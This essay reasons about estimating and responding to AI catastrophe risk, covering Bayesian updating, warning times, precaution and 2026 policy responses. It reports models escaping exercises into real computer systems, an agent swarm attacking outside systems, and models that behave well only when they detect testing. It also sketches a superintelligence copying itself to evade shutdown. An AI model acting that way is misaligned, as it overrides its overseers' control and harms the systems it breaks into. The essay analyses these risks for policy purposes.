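Some readers of the essay replied that a steady drift in one direction can be rational. One gave the example of a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe every year until the end of 2050, and none after that. At the start of 2027 the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or 21.4 per cent. After one safe year it is 20.6 per cent, and at the start of 2041, if there has been no catastrophe, it is 9.6 per cent. The estimate falls after each safe year, but each year it also has a 1 per cent chance of jumping to 100 per cent, so its expected change is zero, as the averaging rule requires. The example assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, the estimate may not fall.

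Markets seem to revise their interest rate forecasts in the same direction for years. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that forecasters can make predictable errors of this kind even if they learn from the evidence correctly, because they don't know what process generates the data. When rates fall, a forecaster can't tell at once whether the fall is temporary or permanent. If it is permanent, the forecaster will keep revising downwards, and the pattern will look obvious only afterwards. People who repeatedly underestimated AI progress may have a similar excuse, but it weakens once they notice that their errors all go the same way.

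Repeated swings are much harder to justify. A consistent reasoner with a credence of 20 per cent has at most a 20/30 = 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30 per cent. To fall back to 20 per cent, their confidence in safety must rise from 70 to 80 per cent, which has at most a 70/80 = 7/8 chance. The chance of going from 20 to 30 per cent and back ten times is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent.

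*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a general test. The test adds up the squares of each change in a credence until the question is settled. For a consistent reasoner who starts at *p*, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*). Take the chance that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0 and the total is (1/4)<sup>2</sup> = 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so the total is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people. By this measure, the forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than they should have.

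Carlsmith's estimate of the risk swings with his mood. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different parts dominate on different days. If so, the swings don't reflect changes in the risk itself, and an average of his estimates over many days is probably a better guide than the estimate from any one day.

Some probability estimates are too imprecise for this kind of reasoning. Carlsmith imagines someone pestered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10<sup>50</sup> and then changes it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The 1/*k* limit makes such a shift almost impossible, so the sensible conclusion is that they never had a precise credence. Carlsmith also thinks that if an old estimate was simply careless, it is better to say "oops" than to stay close to it for consistency. He regards his own 5 per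 cent estimate this way, having more than doubled it soon after publishing it.

### What should a sceptic of 2014 believe now?

The Economist's reviewer called the prospect remote without giving a number. A hypothetical sceptic who agreed in 2014 might have put the chance of AI rivalling humans by 2050 at 20 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrived at 5 per cent. The overall risk would then be 1 per cent.

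Progress since then bears mainly on the 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of evidence is three times as likely if such AI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't, it multiplies the odds by three. Suppose the sceptic assigns a factor of 3 to language models that can discuss almost anything, 4 to agents that can do a day's skilled programming, and 3 to AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems. The odds become 36 to 4, or 90 per cent. These factors are invented, and each has to take account of the earlier evidence. For example, once agents could program for a day, AI's success in mathematics was less surprising than it would have been in 2014.

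If nothing else has changed, the overall risk is now 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. Even complete certainty that such AI was coming would raise it only to 5 per cent. Other answers imply that the sceptic has changed their mind about something besides progress:

| Overall risk the sceptic gives now | Implied risk if such AI arrives | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | Evidence that such AI is much safer than it seemed in 2014 |
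| 4.5% | 5% | Progress in AI, with no news about safety |
| 20% | 22% | Evidence that such AI is much more dangerous, or a decision that the old 5% was a poor guess |

A sceptic who still puts the overall risk at 1 per cent has cut their estimate of the risk of living with such AI by more than three-quarters, even if they feel that their view hasn't changed, and they should be able to say why. A sceptic who has jumped to 20 per cent because the new systems are impressive has raised that estimate, and should be able to justify the increase.

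Some events affect both parts of the estimate. If the sceptic's 5 per cent assumed that people would have 30 years to prepare, then faster progress is a reason to raise it. The warning about extinction that prominent AI researchers signed in 2023 also matters, but only to the extent that it surprised the sceptic. A sceptic who planned to worry when the experts did should have considered in 2014 how likely that was, and allowed for it in the estimate then.

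### How much should good behaviour reassure anyone?

Today's AI systems mostly do what people ask, but Carlsmith once heard someone who was worried about AI say that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". The averaging rule forbids this, because if one result of a test would raise your estimate of the risk, the other must lower it. Suppose you put the risk at 1 per cent, and a test has a 5 per cent chance of catching a model plotting against its makers. If catching one would raise your estimate to 10 per cent, that outcome accounts for 0.05 × 10% = 0.5 percentage points of your present 1 per cent. A clean result must therefore lower your estimate to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53 per cent.

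Getting past an earlier warning unharmed often gives little reassurance, however. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a hypothetical doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was reasonable, because the risk rose with the dose and nobody knew where the limit was.

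The more confident a warning was, the more credibility it loses when the disaster does not happen. Suppose you give even odds to two theories, one that each new step has a 2 per cent chance of disaster and another that it has none. After three safe steps, the probability of the dangerous theory falls only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If the dangerous theory had instead put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent per step, its probability would fall to 0.1 per cent. Anyone who was nearly certain that the models of 2023 would kill everybody should therefore have lost almost all credibility by now, while someone who thought there was a small chance has lost very little.

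Suppose the sceptic's 5 per cent came from a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. Years of mostly good behaviour might have been 90 per cent likely if control is easy and 60 per cent likely if it is hard, since weak models have little to gain from misbehaving. That record lowers the chance that control is hard to about 7 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe to about 3.4 per cent. The sceptic must also account for the break-ins of 2026, when models that were supposed to be doing exercises entered real computer systems. If such incidents were three times as likely in a world where control is hard, the risk rises to about 9 per cent. If the sceptic mostly blames the faulty test set-up and uses a factor of 1.2, it is about 4 per cent. A factor of 1.5 returns the risk to exactly 5 per cent.

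Good behaviour by a model should lower the estimated risk, but how much depends on how a dangerous model would have behaved in the same situation. A model that could detect that it was being tested, or was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, would have passed whether or not it was safe, so its good behaviour should hardly change the estimate.

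## What can usefully be done before the danger is visible?

Someone who has decided how likely a danger is must still decide when to act on it. In a Noema essay, Richards and colleagues advise waiting. They argue that any path to extinction by AI would pass through observable steps, such as the full automation of industry, which would show that a hypothetical danger had become pressing while people could still intervene. They also think that the unknowns grow exponentially as people look further ahead, which makes planning around distant forecasts impractical.

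People who favour waiting until the danger is visible still support work that helps now and might help later, such as teaching people to resist manipulation by AI. Societies also wait before acting on most imaginable dangers, because they couldn't prepare for them all. For waiting to work with AI, people would have to recognise a checkpoint, agree to stop there, and still have time to act.

### Would people see a checkpoint and stop?

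The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice computers exterminating them and turn the machines off, though by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument step by step and find that it depends heavily on what people do with their opportunities to intervene.

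They have little hope for checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, hack into facilities, and store copies of itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down. This argument seems hasty because it considers only a system that is already almost unbeatable. There may be years in which AI can cause serious trouble but can't defeat people, and people could learn a great deal from them. The models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 were at about this stage.

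Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise it. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Some checkpoints also have no clear boundary. Companies automate an economy gradually, so an inspector could not pick out a day when it was about to become fully automated.

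Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that competitors would agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading company joined. They conclude that companies are unlikely to behave better when more money is at stake. That is plausible, but the companies had seen much less evidence of danger in 2023 than they would have after a serious accident.

### How long would a remedy take?

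A sign that everybody recognises is still useless if it comes too late. Let *W* be the warning time, from the first clear sign to the last moment when a remedy would help. Let *R* be the time people take to react to the sign, and *L* the lead time, from starting on the remedy to having it work. Waiting is safe only if

*R* + *L* < *W*.

Suppose a bank worries that AI will soon imitate customers' voices well enough to fool its staff. It could make staff ring customers back on a known number, which would take a month to decide on and two months to introduce. If such fraud would take about a year to become common, and the first few cases would cost little, the bank can wait and learn what the frauds look like before paying for a defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives another case for waiting. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs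 by hand now will soon make little difference.

Suppose governments want to check that no country is secretly training a dangerous AI system, which requires chips that record how people use them. The governments need a year to agree that a warning is real, two years to negotiate a treaty, and four years to design the chips and install them in data centres. If they start when the warning comes and do these things in turn, they will take seven years, which is five years too long if the warning comes two years before the danger. If they had prepared the treaty and the chips beforehand, they would need only the year to agree, and would finish with a year to spare.

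The second case doesn't depend on the danger being likely. Even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that the warning will ever come, governments have to start before it does or give up on that remedy. They may reasonably give it up if it costs too much, but they shouldn't expect it to be available later.

Faster progress makes waiting riskier because it gives people less warning without enabling them to respond faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that rate, two years' warning about AI would shrink to about ten weeks, while diplomats would still need sleep and parliaments would still have recesses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,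 compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Some remedies are available only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the wealth from superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. They could therefore agree in advance to share it, whereas a country that had already won would have no reason to agree.

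### Ways to plan without a forecast

Before paying for a slow remedy, a government may want to study whether it needs one. The value of information is how much better the government can expect to do by having the information before it chooses. Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and a $1 billion safeguard would prevent all the damage. The table shows the expected damage prevented, minus the expected cost of the safeguard, in billions of dollars. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of the study.

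| What the government does | If the danger would do $30 billion of damage | If it would do $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the safeguard now | 0.5 | 14 |
| Builds it only if a perfect study finds danger | 1.45 | 14.95 |
| Builds it only if a study that misses one real danger in ten finds danger | 1.3 | 13.5 |

A perfect study is worth $0.95 billion in both columns, because there is a 95 per cent chance that it saves the government from buying a safeguard it doesn't need. The imperfect study is worth about $0.8 billion if the possible damage is $30 billion, but nothing if the possible damage is $300 billion. At the higher figure, a reassuring result would still leave about a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster and $1.6 billion of expected damage, so the government should build the safeguard whatever the study finds. Even a perfect study is useless if it finishes too late for the safeguard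 to be built. Waiting for more research is therefore harder to justify when the stakes are very high and the remedy is slow.

A government that isn't ready to slow AI down can keep the option open by training inspectors or finding out where the largest data centres are. This costs money and is worthwhile only if somebody would use the option. The option can also lose its value as a country comes to depend on AI. A country could switch off its AI systems for a month without much disruption if people mostly used them to draft emails, but not if its hospitals and power grid relied on them.

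Other measures help in many possible futures. Better computer security protects against criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI, and people can support it without agreeing on which threat is worst. But a measure that helps a little in many futures may do very little in the worst one; for example, a stronger firewall won't stop an AI system that a company has already given access to its network.

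Companies can also promise to take a particular step if an agreed sign appears, such as halting training when a model can do most of their researchers' work. A sceptic can accept such a promise because they expect never to have to keep it. But a promise made easily for that reason will be harder to keep once the sign appears, and the company may be the one that decides whether it has. The sign can also be hard to judge, as METR found when it tried to determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

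### Can precaution forbid everything?

Precautionary rules are meant to guide decisions when the evidence is incomplete. Under a mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective. A stricter rule would forbid an activity until somebody had shown it to be safe.

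The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict rule forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Nobody can show that it is safe to build much more capable AI, or to refuse to build it. Refusing could mean going without an AI that would have stopped the next pandemic, or letting a dictatorship build it first. People can follow the strict rule only by ignoring some of the risks.

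In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they can't estimate the probabilities reliably, don't care much about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. The dispute over AI forecasts suggests that the first condition holds, and extinction satisfies the third. The second is doubtful, because Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and patients with those diseases would care very much about that. Gardiner's rule therefore gives more support to a few months of testing, which postpones the benefits, than to a permanent ban, which gives them up.

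### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive.

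Chemists developed CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants. Nobody suspected that they would damage the ozone layer until 1974, and by then people all over the world were using them. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. This late remedy still worked because the damage built up slowly and was reversible.

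Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this might mean keeping staff who can do the work without it, and being slow to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies. A company that follows this advice gives up some of the savings and sales that made AI attractive.

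People who act early may also make things worse without knowing it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as safety research, and it helped developers make language models that follow instructions. It also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew enormous sums into the race to build more capable systems. Nobody can test whether the risk would now be higher or lower without that research.

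Anthropic itself raises the same doubt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also push its rivals towards safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts good recruits. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders can't easily measure either effect. But doing nothing can be harmful too, so the uncertainty is mainly a reason to choose steps that people can evaluate soon and reverse if necessary.

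### Asteroids and altered genes

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cause a global disaster. Astronomers reached that goal in about thirteen years, and for most of that time NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search. None of the large asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Smaller asteroids have been harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those more than 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half, and a space telescope to find most of the rest will cost over $1 billion.

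Early discovery matters because deflection takes time to work. If an asteroid's speed changes by one centimetre a second, it will be about 3,000 kilometres off its old course after ten years but only 300 after one, ignoring the effects of its orbit. The survey's small budget fits Richards and colleagues' view that asteroids need not be a top priority, but astronomers still started looking before they had seen a dangerous one.

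AI is a harder case than asteroids. An AI system may behave differently when it is being watched, and companies can make money by building systems that may be dangerous. Precautions may also require competitors to give something up, whereas astronomers could carry out most of the search for asteroids without asking for such a sacrifice.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories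 and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. By 1982 patients could get insulin made by altered bacteria. The absence of accidents doesn't prove that the rules prevented any, but the pause did little harm and did not prevent the benefits.

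The biologists had several advantages over today's AI companies. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them relied on public grants that the government could withhold. Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. Researchers also knew roughly what they had to contain and could physically confine it. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will stop for several months before anyone has been hurt, but weaker evidence that companies will stop when a rival might overtake them.

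### What people did as AI came nearer

Some preparation began early. Researchers were publishing lists of practical AI safety problems by 2016, and laws passed in the European Union in 2024 and California in 2025 put safety duties on developers of the most capable models. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently in the world. It compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

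His answer is convincing for experiments, which need a capable model to work on, but less so for laws, inspections and treaties, which take a long time to set up and don't need one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option to slow down together because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

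Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

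These ideas drew criticism. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that competition was dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race. In October, safety advocates complained that a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

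Anthropic also voluntarily pledged that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

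The pledge may set research back by less than 14 days, because older models can continue the work. If a new model would double the speed of research, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would have done in seven, so the company loses only a week. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses, that adds up to six weeks. Anthropic does describe the pledge as an experiment and a small first step, and two weeks may be long enough to catch some faults, but it is far too short to negotiate a treaty.

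### Did the warnings lead to action?

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that called for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation the government's answer to an alarming run of safety failures. A government task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

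The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

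Richards and colleagues were partly right. Signs of danger appeared before any catastrophe, and companies and governments responded within months. The incidents seem to have influenced them more than years of argument had. But people inside the companies sometimes ignored the signs. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

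The response was also slow given how little warning Amodei thinks people have. He estimated in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, only about six weeks to seven months will be left when the minimum standards are due. He may well be wrong about the timing, but nobody has shown that people have much longer.

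Most of the companies' promises so far would help people notice a problem. But under a voluntary accord, a company can still release a model that an auditor has judged dangerous.
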